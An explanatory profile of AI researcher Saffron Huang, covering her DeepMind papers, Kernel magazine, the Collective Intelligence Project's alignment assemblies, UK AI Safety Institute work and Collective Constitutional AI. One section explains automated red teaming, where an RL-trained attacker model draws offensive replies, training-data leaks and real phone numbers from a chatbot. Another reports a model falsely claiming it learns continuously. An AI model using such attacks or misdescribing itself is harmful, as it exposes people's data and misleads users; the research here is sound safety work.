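# Saffron Huang: career and work in AI research and governance

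## Education, DeepMind and Kernel Magazine

Saffron Huang is an AI researcher from New Zealand who studies how AI affects society and how the public can influence the way companies build it. Huang works on the societal impacts team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and earlier co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that tries to give the public a say over new technologies. In 2024 TIME named Huang and the other co-founder, Divya Siddarth, among the hundred most influential people in AI.

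Huang finished a bachelor's degree at Harvard in 2020 and became a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Huang also co-founded Kernel, a print magazine about technology that published its first issue in 2021. Huang began working at CIP in September 2022, later joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), and moved to Anthropic in September 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Saffron Huang*, lists the same employers as Huang's own website.

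### Harvard

Huang grew up in New Zealand and decided by high school to go to college abroad. Her Harvard degree was in applied mathematics and computer science, with minors in government and German, and she also took courses in film and the ethics of data science. According to a 2023 *Alumni profile* from Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, her interest in AI began at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research centre. The common theme of her research there was using AI to simulate people in order to learn about human society. She also had a summer internship at the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, where she worked on AI's effect on international relations.

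Huang gives most of the credit for her later direction to a trip to Peru over the winter break in 2019, when she studied what illegal mining was doing to the Amazon River. The damage turned out to be largely a political and economic problem, though it had looked like an engineering one. Without political will, she told Harvard SEAS, "there's not a lot of stuff you can do on the technical front". She was running a policy organisation by then, and people in that position tend to tell tidy stories about how they got there. But her minor in government and her Foreign Office internship show that politics was already part of the plan. So does an early essay for Palladium Magazine, "Harvard Creates Managers Instead of Elites", which she discussed on the magazine's podcast in July 2020.

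### DeepMind

Huang first went to DeepMind as an intern and joined full time after graduating. Public biographies don't give the months, but a February 2022 paper lists her as a DeepMind researcher. CIP was founded that September. She later described DeepMind as "kind of like academia, but with product managers", and said it could pursue ideas that would bring no benefit for five or ten years.

On her website, Huang calls her work at DeepMind "a hodgepodge" and lists language models, human-AI interaction, conceptual reasoning, value alignment and multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually does more of whatever scored well. In the multi-agent version, several agents learn in a shared environment, where each one's best action depends on what the others do. For example, if four agents fish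 the same pond and each is rewarded for its own catch, each gains in the short run by taking more, and the pond is soon empty. Much of the research in this area concerns how agents might learn to avoid such outcomes, and Huang told Harvard SEAS that DeepMind made her interested in "how we can teach AI to be more cooperative". However, her list of publications has no paper on the subject. Her papers from these years are about language models and human judgements of fairness.

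A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these predictions, P(X) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it assigns high probability to real text. To generate text, the model samples a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

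In 2021 it was still unclear how much of what people wanted from language models would come simply from making them bigger. For *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models, ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest, Gopher, had more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3 from the year before, which had 175 billion. Gopher beat the best published language models on about 81% of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and identifying toxic language, and much less with logic and mathematics. Larger models were also more likely to respond to a toxic prompt with toxic text, even though they were better at recognising toxicity when asked to classify it.

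Huang is the twenty-third of eighty listed authors, which suggests a place on the team but doesn't show a specific role. Authorship is similarly limited evidence of Huang's role in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2022), usually known as RETRO. Huang lists Sebastian Borgeaud and Arthur Mensch as its first authors. Gopher predicts text using only its parameters, while RETRO can also look up related passages in a database of trillions of tokens, which improves its predictions.

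### Red teaming one model with another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists Huang higher among its authors than any of her other DeepMind papers. Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for harmful or faulty behaviour before its users encounter it. The standard cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Developers had mostly relied on people to write the probing questions, which is slow and expensive. The paper uses a language model to write them instead.

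In their procedure, an attacking model writes a question and the target model answers it. A classifier, a smaller model trained to detect offensive text, then uses the question and answer to estimate the probability that the answer is offensive. The attacker and the target were both Gopher, with the target prompted to behave as a chatbot. Nobody has to write the questions, and people only need to read the answers the classifier flags, so the procedure can run hundreds of thousands of times.

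In the simplest version, the researchers prompted the attacker with the words "List of questions to ask someone:" and the numeral 1, and it generated half a million distinct questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them, or 18,444. Most of the questions were innocent small talk, but the chatbot would go along with a dubious premise or answer with an insult.

To get a higher rate, Perez and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for questions that drew offensive answers. Left to itself, an attacker trained like this finds one question that works and repeats it forever. The team therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the attacker's starting behaviour, so that training minimised

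α × (drift penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss).

With α at 0.3, the weakest penalty tested, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, so it was mostly finding the same real weakness repeatedly. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as those paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

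The same method also found other kinds of harm. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least thirteen consecutive words of its training data. When asked for phone numbers, it gave them in 3,206 of 100,000 replies, including real personal numbers and a hospital's line that it offered as its own. The team could trace some failures to the training text. One joke about dyslexic people occurred there 546 times, so a developer could remove it before training the next model.

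The percentages are only as reliable as the classifier, which decides what counts as offensive. The procedure misses any offensive content the classifier fails to recognise. Perez and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the method alongside human testers. Their results support this combination. Of the hundred phrases in the chatbot's replies most associated with offence, 37 never appeared in the human-written dataset, while the human adversaries asked far more openly offensive questions than the model did.

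Huang is second of the nine authors and lists talks on the paper at two research conferences in 2022, so she probably contributed substantially. Other laboratories were working on the same problem. In September 2022, Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* with a dataset of 38,961 attacks. The paper compared several types of model at three sizes and found that only those trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they got larger.

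### Choosing principles behind a veil

Red teaming requires someone to decide first what counts as harm, and the last of the DeepMind papers is about how to make such decisions fairly. It appeared in PNAS in April 2023, after Huang had co-founded CIP, but the team had deposited its data by May 2022.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles for a society are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they will occupy. He expected people in that situation to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise total welfare. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested which principles people choose behind the veil, in five studies with 2,508 online participants. Huang was the fourth of the paper's eight authors.

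Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. Some players had fields with many trees and others had few, and an AI assistant would help according to a principle that the participant chose. Under one principle, it would collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with rich fields. Under the other, it would help whoever was most disadvantaged at the start. The control group learned which field they had before choosing a principle, while the veil group learned this only afterwards.

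People behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often than the control group did in four of the five studies. In the first study, which was small, their odds of making that choice were 9.3 times as high. In the two large preregistered studies, for which the researchers had fixed their plans in advance, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high.

After the harvest, once the veil was gone, the researchers assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would now prefer. Some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off were now in a rich field, where that choice would put them at a disadvantage. In the second study, 66% of such participants from the veil group kept their principle, compared with 30% from the control group. Most of those who had chosen to maximise and then landed in a poor field abandoned their principle, whether or not they had chosen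 it behind the veil.

Concern for fairness seems to explain this better than people's wish to insure themselves against a bad draw. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of fairness, because participants gave their explanations after choosing and may have been justifying choices made for other reasons.

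The fifth study complicates the findings. Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only bar charts of the outcomes, and found no significant effect of the veil on choices. They take this to mean that people need words to reason morally. It could also mean that the effect depends on a phrase like "most disadvantaged", in which case anyone using the method for real decisions would have to worry about who writes the descriptions. The participants also all lived in the United Kingdom, chose between two principles and played for a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50. These conditions are very different from choosing rules for an AI system that millions of people use.

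### Kernel and "What is Technology?"

Alongside her engineering work, Huang wrote about engineers' responsibilities to other people. Much of this writing appeared through Reboot, a publication and volunteer community for people who work in technology and want to think critically about it. According to her website, Huang co-founded Kernel, Reboot's print magazine. Jasmine Sun and Jessica Dai founded Reboot itself in 2020, according to Reboot's page.

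Kernel grew out of a month-long retreat in Asheville, North Carolina, where eleven technologists gathered to think and write. Most of them had known each other only from Twitter, if at all. The magazine's core team was Jasmine Wang as editor-in-chief, Huang as creative director in charge of the design, Emily Liu as managing editor and Jessica Zhou as web director. Reboot said in the launch announcement that the magazine contained fourteen pieces, had taken six months of work and involved more than twenty volunteers, most of whom had not been in Asheville. Reboot also planned to put surplus subscription money into a common treasury and let members vote on how to spend it.

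The first issue came out in October 2021. (The year can be inferred because Reboot told readers on a Friday that a discount ending on October 8 had a week left, and October 8 was a Friday in 2021.) The issue had sections on the past, the present and the future. Huang introduced the section on the past and contributed an essay, "What is Technology?", to the one on the present.

Huang had originally written the essay for *Letters to a Young Technologist*, a collection by a group of friends that was already online by September 2021, when Montone (2021) recommended it to a developers' mailing list. Huang defines a piece of technology as something that makes one path to an end easier than the others, so it always has a built-in purpose. A designer chooses that purpose, and users add meanings of their own. Calling technology neutral overlooks the purpose, the added meanings and the designer's power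 to choose. In a companion essay, "To Be a Technologist is to be Human", Huang counts anyone who invents, implements or repurposes technology as a technologist, and wants the public to hold them all to a higher ethical standard.

Other writers in the same circle took up the idea. In *Value Beyond Instrumentalization*, Wang thanks Huang for feedback and turns the idea into a rule that people should not work on something if they would not want to live in the world where it succeeds massively. Tender Buttons' *On being a technologist*, written during a sabbatical, quotes Huang's remark that "[b]ringing something into existence is in fact endorsing that thing itself". The essayist finds the idea profound and a little frightening, and would rather not see all of life as a means to an end.

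"Endorsing" may be too strong. People build things they have doubts about, for a salary or because a competitor will build them anyway, and others often use a tool for purposes its maker never considered. The weaker claim, that a designer makes some futures easier to reach than others and should answer for it, still holds in these cases and is enough for Huang's purpose. In Kernel she asks technologists "what are the desires and dreams worth specifying". In the essay, the technologist chooses among possible futures. A year later, with CIP, Huang set out to bring the public into that choice.

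## Founding the Collective Intelligence Project

Huang and Siddarth founded CIP in September 2022, according to Harvard SEAS. Andresen (2023) dates the founding to 2023 in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article for OpenAI's forum, but that was probably the year of the public launch. Siddarth, Huang and Jasmine Wang, apparently the same Wang who edited Kernel, announced the launch on the Effective Altruism Forum together with a whitepaper. The whitepaper mentions the reversal of China's zero-Covid policy, so it can't be older than December 2022. CIP's team page lists only Huang and Siddarth as founders.

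Huang had come from DeepMind and felt that the debate about AI left out its political economy: who funds the technology and who makes decisions about it. Siddarth had a Stanford degree in decision analysis and worked as a political economist in Microsoft's Office of the CTO. Huang told Scott, in *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, that the two were "thinking about similar things from slightly different angles". Siddarth had worked on data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and decide together who may use it, and on quadratic funding, a way of distributing matching money that favours projects with many small donors. Siddarth wanted to apply mechanisms like these to powerful new technologies.

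The term "collective intelligence" usually refers to research on how groups pool information, from bee colonies to crowdsourced weather data. Huang's use of the term draws more on her time at DeepMind, where she and her colleagues thought of intelligence as acting effectively towards a goal. By that definition, a society can know a great deal and still be unintelligent if its members can't agree on goals or organise themselves to reach them.

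### The trilemma

In the whitepaper, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project describe a "transformative technology trilemma". Transformative technologies are those likely to change society significantly, such as birth control, air travel or the internet. People debating how to govern them tend to assume society must sacrifice one of three goals: progress (better technology), participation (public input and self-determination) or safety (avoiding disproportionate risks).

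The founders call the sacrifice of safety "capitalist acceleration". Startups race for profit, the public takes part only as consumers and investors, and a company might use gene editing on pathogens with little oversight. Under "authoritarian technocracy", a few trusted institutions control dangerous technology and monitor everyone else. This might help a government respond to a pandemic, but it takes away people's rights and leaves planners without enough information. "Shared stagnation" keeps power local and widely shared but sacrifices progress, so society does not invest in things like nuclear power and new medicines.

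Huang and Siddarth thought none of the three goals had to be sacrificed, because they blamed the trade-offs largely on existing institutions. Markets, elections and corporations are all inventions for making decisions together, and people can invent better ones. In the whitepaper, they acknowledge that some trade-offs will remain. They want people to make these based on actual outcomes and good information about what the public prefers, instead of assuming in advance which goal to sacrifice.

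This is a bet on research. The whitepaper does not argue that better institutions could always deliver all three, and some of the conflict looks hard to remove. For example, consulting the public takes time, which a company in a race will count as lost progress. But the founders only need the weaker claim that current institutions are far from the best available compromise, which is much easier to believe.

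They planned to find out what people want, which they called value elicitation, and to design organisations that would act on the answers, including a "CI corporation" that would cap investors' returns. Huang also hoped to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to compare organisational designs in simulation, and CIP held a workshop on this in Oxford in April 2023. The value elicitation work soon produced more visible results.

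### How an alignment assembly works

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) calls its public input processes alignment assemblies. The best-documented early assembly took place in June 2023, with OpenAI as a "committed audience", in CIP's words. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports the method and results in full.

The organisers start by choosing a decision that public input could change, in this case which evaluations to build. An evaluation tests how a model behaves or what effects it has. Huang thought researchers couldn't settle this alone because they don't know everything people are doing with the technology. CIP also liked the subject because researchers can build separate tests for different concerns, such as bias and manipulation, rather than having to choose between them.

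CIP recruited a sample of 1,000 Americans that matched the census on age, gender, income and region, and asked each person to finish a sentence about what they would want to make sure of in "making AI safe for the public". Few people have views on how to design an evaluation, so the organisers asked about worries and left experts to turn those worries into evaluations.

CIP used a wiki survey platform called All Our Ideas. Participants see two statements side by side, pick the more important one and get another pair. They can also submit new statements for others to vote on. The software scores each statement based on its wins and losses, so a score of 67 means, roughly, that a statement wins two contests out of three. CIP wrote the first 92 statements and participants added 44 that passed moderation, for a total of 136.

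CIP has also used Polis, where participants vote on one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that win support in every group. Polis is better than a wiki survey for showing where a divided public agrees, but worse for setting priorities.

### What the public said

The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, and should not rely too much on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. Participants wrote all of the top five statements. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) treats this as evidence that the public expanded the experts' agenda. That may be so, but several of the top statements were very general (one was that AI should help people and not hurt them) or combined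 two or three wishes in one statement, which gives voters more reasons to pick it.

CIP sorted the statements into fifteen categories. Oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores, ahead of every specific type of risk, and misuse scored highest among the risks. CIP concluded that people reject a "Wild West" and care more about good governance than about any particular danger. The lowest-ranked statement, with a score of 20, was a call to drop regulations and let AI "run wild". However, the third-lowest was that AI is dangerous and governments should regulate it like nuclear weapons. Participants seem to have wanted moderate regulation, a little less than CIP's headline suggests.

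Moderation also limited what the survey could find. CIP removed statements that it could not act on, such as one saying that humankind shouldn't be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This makes sense if the aim is to choose evaluations, but the results are not evidence that the public wanted AI development to continue, because the survey did not offer stopping it as an answer.

After the vote, six participants joined a roundtable with OpenAI. One woman said she could see herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT, comparing this to how GPS had stopped people from memorising routes. Another participant learned that chatbots don't generally update themselves from conversations, so he could not "teach" his. The discussion shaped CIP's finding on overreliance, which otherwise depends heavily on the single top-ranked statement. The category for AI's effects on thinking skills ranked only twelfth of fifteen.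 The six had volunteered and gone through a short screening call, so they were less representative than the thousand.

CIP made six recommendations. It asked companies to monitor the effects of their models after release, build evaluations for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, and share data on how people use AI, a subject Huang later studied at Anthropic. It also called for clearer public information and permanent forums for public input.

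Huang told Scott that organisers must get the decision-maker "to commit to implementing public input". OpenAI had promised only to attend the roundtable, consider the findings and respond. In its reply, the company agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and mentioned related work already under way, but it didn't address the six recommendations individually or promise a new test.

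### Speed against depth

CIP's whitepaper listed a citizens' assembly among its first projects. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people meets over several days or longer, hears from experts, debates and agrees on recommendations. By August 2023, Huang was describing such assemblies as "super useful" but too expensive and slow for the many smaller decisions that companies like OpenAI keep making. She wanted a lighter process that anyone could run, with the results from different places collected.

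The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and of a global assembly at more than $10 million in *2024*, its review of that year. CIP's first Global Dialogue, an online consultation of 1,200 people in 68 countries, cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much.

CIP acknowledges that the expensive methods offer more depth. Someone clicking through pairs of statements doesn't hear evidence or have to answer objections, and has little reason to change their mind. The participant who hoped to teach his chatbot used the technology and cared enough to attend a roundtable, yet he learned a basic fact about it only after the vote. A quick survey can show a company what worries people now, but it is weaker evidence of what they would want after a few days of study, which may be more useful for a hard policy question. Andresen reports that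 CIP and OpenAI hoped language models would ease this trade-off by helping to run discussions and summarise thousands of free-form answers.

### Taiwan and OpenAI's grants

Civic technologists in Taiwan had already used the online platform Polis to find statements with broad support and then built legislation on them. In 2023 CIP worked with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, on an assembly about how the country should respond to generative AI. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* describes a process that covered copyright, compensation, bias and public services, and whose results were meant to structure a government Ideathon and inform policy over the following year. Tang's ministry ran a nationwide assembly on information integrity in March 2024. Tang left office that year and joined CIP in May as a senior research fellow.

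In 2023 OpenAI called for proposals for democratic ways to decide how AI should behave, and it later worked with ten teams. Huang told Scott that CIP "had a hand in shaping" the call, without saying which parts. She noted that the call favoured new tools and processes that a company could build into its technology. This suited CIP, which wanted many people to run assemblies and was too small to hold them all itself.

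CIP's closeness to the companies gave Huang and Siddarth access to people who could act on the results, but it also meant that OpenAI could take credit for listening while still making every decision itself. In their next experiment, with Anthropic, they went further, and a model was trained on principles that the public had helped write.

### The digital commons

The assemblies asked people what they wanted from AI. Huang and Siddarth had also been working on what AI companies owe the public for the material they train on. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) treats Wikipedia, public code, online forums and the infrastructure behind them as a commons, a resource that many people share and that careless use can ruin. AI companies train their models on all of this and may keep most of the profit.

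The models may also damage the commons they depend on. They produce text and images much faster than people can, often with errors that are hard to spot. As this material spreads online, developers train new models on it, which can lower the quality of those models. People who get answers from a chatbot stop visiting the sites the answers came from, and so stop contributing to them. Artists and programmers who don't want to supply training data may move their work behind logins, shrinking the commons further.

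The paper defines a commons as a resource that one person's use leaves less of for others. This is true of fish, but reading a Wikipedia article leaves no less of it for others. The argument works better if the scarce things are reliability and people's willingness to contribute, since AI could reduce both. In 2023 there was little evidence of how much it would, and Huang and Siddarth said that researchers had studied few of the risks and none extensively. Their closest example was Wikipedia in smaller languages such as Cebuano, where bots had written most of the articles and researchers had trained models on the results.

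They found problems with the usual remedies. Under a data dividend, a government taxes companies for using data and spends the money on the public, but it is unclear which companies should pay or how to count the data. Stricter copyright might fail in court because most training is probably fair use under American law, although they thought artists whose style a model imitates had a stronger case. Stricter copyright could also favour companies that already own large collections. Paying individuals for their data would be difficult because much of the web is anonymous. It would also reward people for spending more time online and would not improve the quality of the commons.

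They proposed three alternatives:

- Companies, researchers and others would form consortia to monitor AI's effects, audit models and set standards.
- AI companies would contribute high-quality datasets to the commons, along with data on how people use their models.
- People who supply specialist data or feedback for training would receive a stake in the model or a say in how the company runs it. A group of artists, for example, could train an image model on their own work and govern it together.

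The artists' model seems the easiest to try, because the contributors are known and have something the developer needs. The other two require more of the companies. Huang and Siddarth expected the consortia to be voluntary and warned that established firms might capture them. They also said that sharing datasets would reduce companies' "moats", their protection from competitors, which gives the leading firms a good reason to refuse.

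The question was still open in 2025, when *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, which came out of a European Commission workshop, cited their paper alongside newer research on how generative AI affects online knowledge communities.

### The UK AI Safety Institute

On 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team inside the British government, announced that Huang and Siddarth would join on secondment to help develop "social evaluations" of advanced models. The Taskforce wanted a neutral body to test AI so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". After hosting an international AI summit that November, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) listed societal impacts as one of the institute's four areas of testing, along with misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards.

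Huang says she was on the institute's founding team and helped start its Societal Impacts team. Siddarth led its work on AI and democracy. According to TIME, the two also set up a programme to ask the public which risks the institute should test for in new models. TIME doesn't report what the public answered or whether the institute changed its tests. Huang worked there from September 2023 until sometime in 2024, before she joined Anthropic that September.

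CIP also says it co-led work at the institute on anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat machines as human. This probably refers to the AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?*, a survey of 1,583 British adults from March 2024, although the institute's write-up doesn't mention CIP. Half the participants saw each statement and half saw its opposite, because people tend to agree with survey statements. About 61% objected to chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness. Participants also opposed relationships with AI by 65% to 17%, even if these made someone less lonely.

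In CIP's American survey, by contrast, a statement about preventing people from becoming too attached to chatbots ranked among the five lowest. The two results are compatible, because British respondents said whether they approved of such relationships, while Americans compared the problem with others. People can strongly dislike something and still think regulators have more urgent work, so an institute choosing what to test would need to ask both questions.

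Siddarth is still CIP's executive director. CIP's current team page lists Huang as "Co-Founder & Board Director (Secretary)", while an older copy lists her as "Co-Founder & Technology Advisor". Her website and the Knight First Amendment Institute also describe her as an advisor to CIP.

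## The public constitution experiment and the move to Anthropic

In March 2023 Huang and Siddarth approached Anthropic about working together. Field (2025), in the Verge article *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, traces the public constitution experiment to the brainstorming session that followed. They worked with the company's societal impacts team, which then consisted only of Deep Ganguli, Esin Durmus and Alex Tamkin. In October the two organisations announced that they had trained a language model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on.

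### Training on a constitution

Developers often teach a chatbot how to behave by paying people to compare pairs of its answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. This works, but it spreads the chatbot's values over tens of thousands of judgements that nobody can easily read.

Anthropic's alternative, Constitutional AI, starts with a constitution, a written list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. A grader model then picks which of two answers better fits a given principle. The grader's choices replace human judgements about harm, although Anthropic still uses human feedback to teach helpfulness.

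Anthropic employees had put together the constitution for Claude. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) saw a chance for the public to take part, because people who could never adjust a model's parameters can still write a rule in plain English. The nonprofit's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* called the technique a promising starting point for an alignment assembly.

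### Collecting the rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper with the same title as the blog post, describes the method in full. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. The company's tools didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race.

To take part, people had to say that in the past month they had read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this filter because pilot participants had submitted a lot of nonsense. They didn't expect it to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that standard is much easier to meet than the filter's, so the sample probably leaned towards people already interested in AI.

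Participants voted on the rules in Polis, which the team modified so that people had to cast 30 votes before they could add a rule. The team supplied 21 example statements, seven of them from Anthropic's constitution. The public contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person.

The participants never talked to one another, although TIME wrote that they "discussed" the issues. Huang and colleagues list deliberation among the improvements they would like to see. They also suggest showing people examples of a model's behaviour, since it's hard to know how an abstract rule will work in practice.

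### From votes to principles

Only 275 statements passed moderation, which CIP handled alone using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. Many of the rejected statements were duplicates, gibberish or insults. Some were requests for things a constitution can't provide, such as knowledge of current events. It was not always clear which statements belonged in this last group. For example, CIP rejected a statement that AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so, though the statement also expresses a view about how AI ought to behave.

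Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group would agree:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a rule. About 76% of all voters support it, enough to win an ordinary vote, but its GAC is only 0.38.

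The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and kept the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at a GAC of 0.723. Matching the number made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail, but the choice of 95 was not based on public opinion. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off.

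Three of the statements that passed were about disability. One said AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, another that it should be understanding of them, and a third that it should be adaptable and flexible as well. Each must have had the support of at least 72% of both groups, because the product of two probabilities can't reach 0.723 if either is lower than that. The researchers merged the three into principle 14 of 75, an instruction to the grader to favour the answer that shows the most understanding of disabled people and adapts best to their needs.

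Merging duplicate statements was another judgement call. A request that several people make independently may matter more to the public, but after merging it counts only once. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice. The word "harmless" appeared six times in Anthropic's own constitution, so any difference between the resulting models could come partly from repetition as well as from the values themselves.

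The paper's appendix lists who did what, so Huang's role is clearer than in her DeepMind papers. Huang, Siddarth, Ganguli and Anthropic's Liane Lovitt designed and led the project and worked on turning statements into principles. Huang built the public interface, analysed the votes and led the writing of the paper. She and Siddarth ran the public input stage. Lovitt managed the project and analysed the constitutions' content, and Ganguli led model training and evaluation.

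### What the public wanted

The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. More than half its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on preventing bad behaviour. Anthropic's also had rules missing from the public one, such as not appearing to give medical advice.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". I would put less weight on this because it's easy to agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind. The constitution excluded the statements that split the groups, including one that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

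The filter that protected minorities also removed the hardest questions. The team left the model to handle conflicts between the remaining principles, which include one for conversation "without filter" and another for the least scary response.

### Comparing the two models

The team trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a smaller and cheaper version of Claude. They used the same data, settings and random seeds for both, so that only the constitution differed. Early versions might answer "hey" by apologising for their previous inappropriate and harmful responses. The researchers had given harmlessness too much weight in training, so they reduced it.

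The finished models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 72.4% for the model with Anthropic's constitution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the public model scored 85.6% and the other model 85.2%.

Human raters also chatted with two models at a time and picked the better answer. Their choices showed no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this difference "only just statistically significant" in one place but treats the models as equivalent elsewhere. Its results table also labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

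The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small, and thinks the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the larger improvement on disability. The emphasis on objectivity could have helped too, since the right answer to these questions is that there isn't enough information.

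With either constitution, the models' answers to political questions were closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. The public model matched every political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more willing to state facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landings were real, while the other model said it had no view on controversial claims.

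Public principles could also make answers worse. One favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning. The other model correctly said that it didn't learn from experience. A participant in CIP's earlier assembly with OpenAI had believed that he could teach his chatbot, and the public's principle seems to have led the model to encourage the same mistake.

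### Does the model follow its constitution?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether a model obeys a particular principle, and they offer examples as preliminary evidence. In one, they asked the public model whether it agreed with its own principle against giving information without high confidence. It answered that accuracy should be a high priority, which they count as agreement. But in the full answer, printed in the appendix, the model added that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is close to the opposite of the principle.

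The training may have been part of the problem. The grader needs prompts on which a principle makes a difference, but the team used the same prompts for both constitutions. A model can't learn much from a rule about disability if few of the prompts involve disability. Anthropic calls this choice of prompts "likely a mistake" that the team noticed too late.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on Anthropic's 58 principles. For each principle, another copy of Llama judged whether the trained model's answers fitted it better than the original model's. The trained model won only 45.5% of these comparisons on average. It won 63% on avoiding threats and aggression, but 25% on putting the good of humanity before its own interests. In general it did better on specific prohibitions than on positive, abstract ideals.

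This would be bad news for a public constitution made up mostly of positive principles. However, Kyrychenko and colleagues used a simpler training method and a much smaller model than Anthropic's leading ones, and they also used a small model as the judge. Their results are a good reason to test each principle but don't show how well the 2023 model followed the public's principles.

### Whose rules?

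In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholar Caputo objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles chosen by vote govern the model for everyone, including people who disagree with them. Caputo points to the groups' disagreements over marginalised communities and the common good, and asks whether people should be able to set the values of the AI they use in private.

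Group-aware consensus partly addresses this. Neither of those disputed statements became a principle, and no statement passed without broad support in both groups. But the method protects only the groups the software finds. A person who disagrees with most of their own group can still be outvoted, and has to use the same model as everyone else.

The Collective Intelligence Project favors something between one model for everyone and one for each person. It has since developed Community Models, a platform that lets communities shape models using their own knowledge and principles. This would give dissenters more options, although some members of each community may still disagree with the majority.

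The sample also came from a single country, while people use Claude all over the world. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers included a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives among their examples, but the public constitution has no such principle. Huang and colleagues warn against treating the results as the views of other publics, or even of the American public as a whole.

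### What reached Claude

Participants read in the instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They did so on a small scale. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, about disability, to Claude's constitution. Most of the constitution's other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

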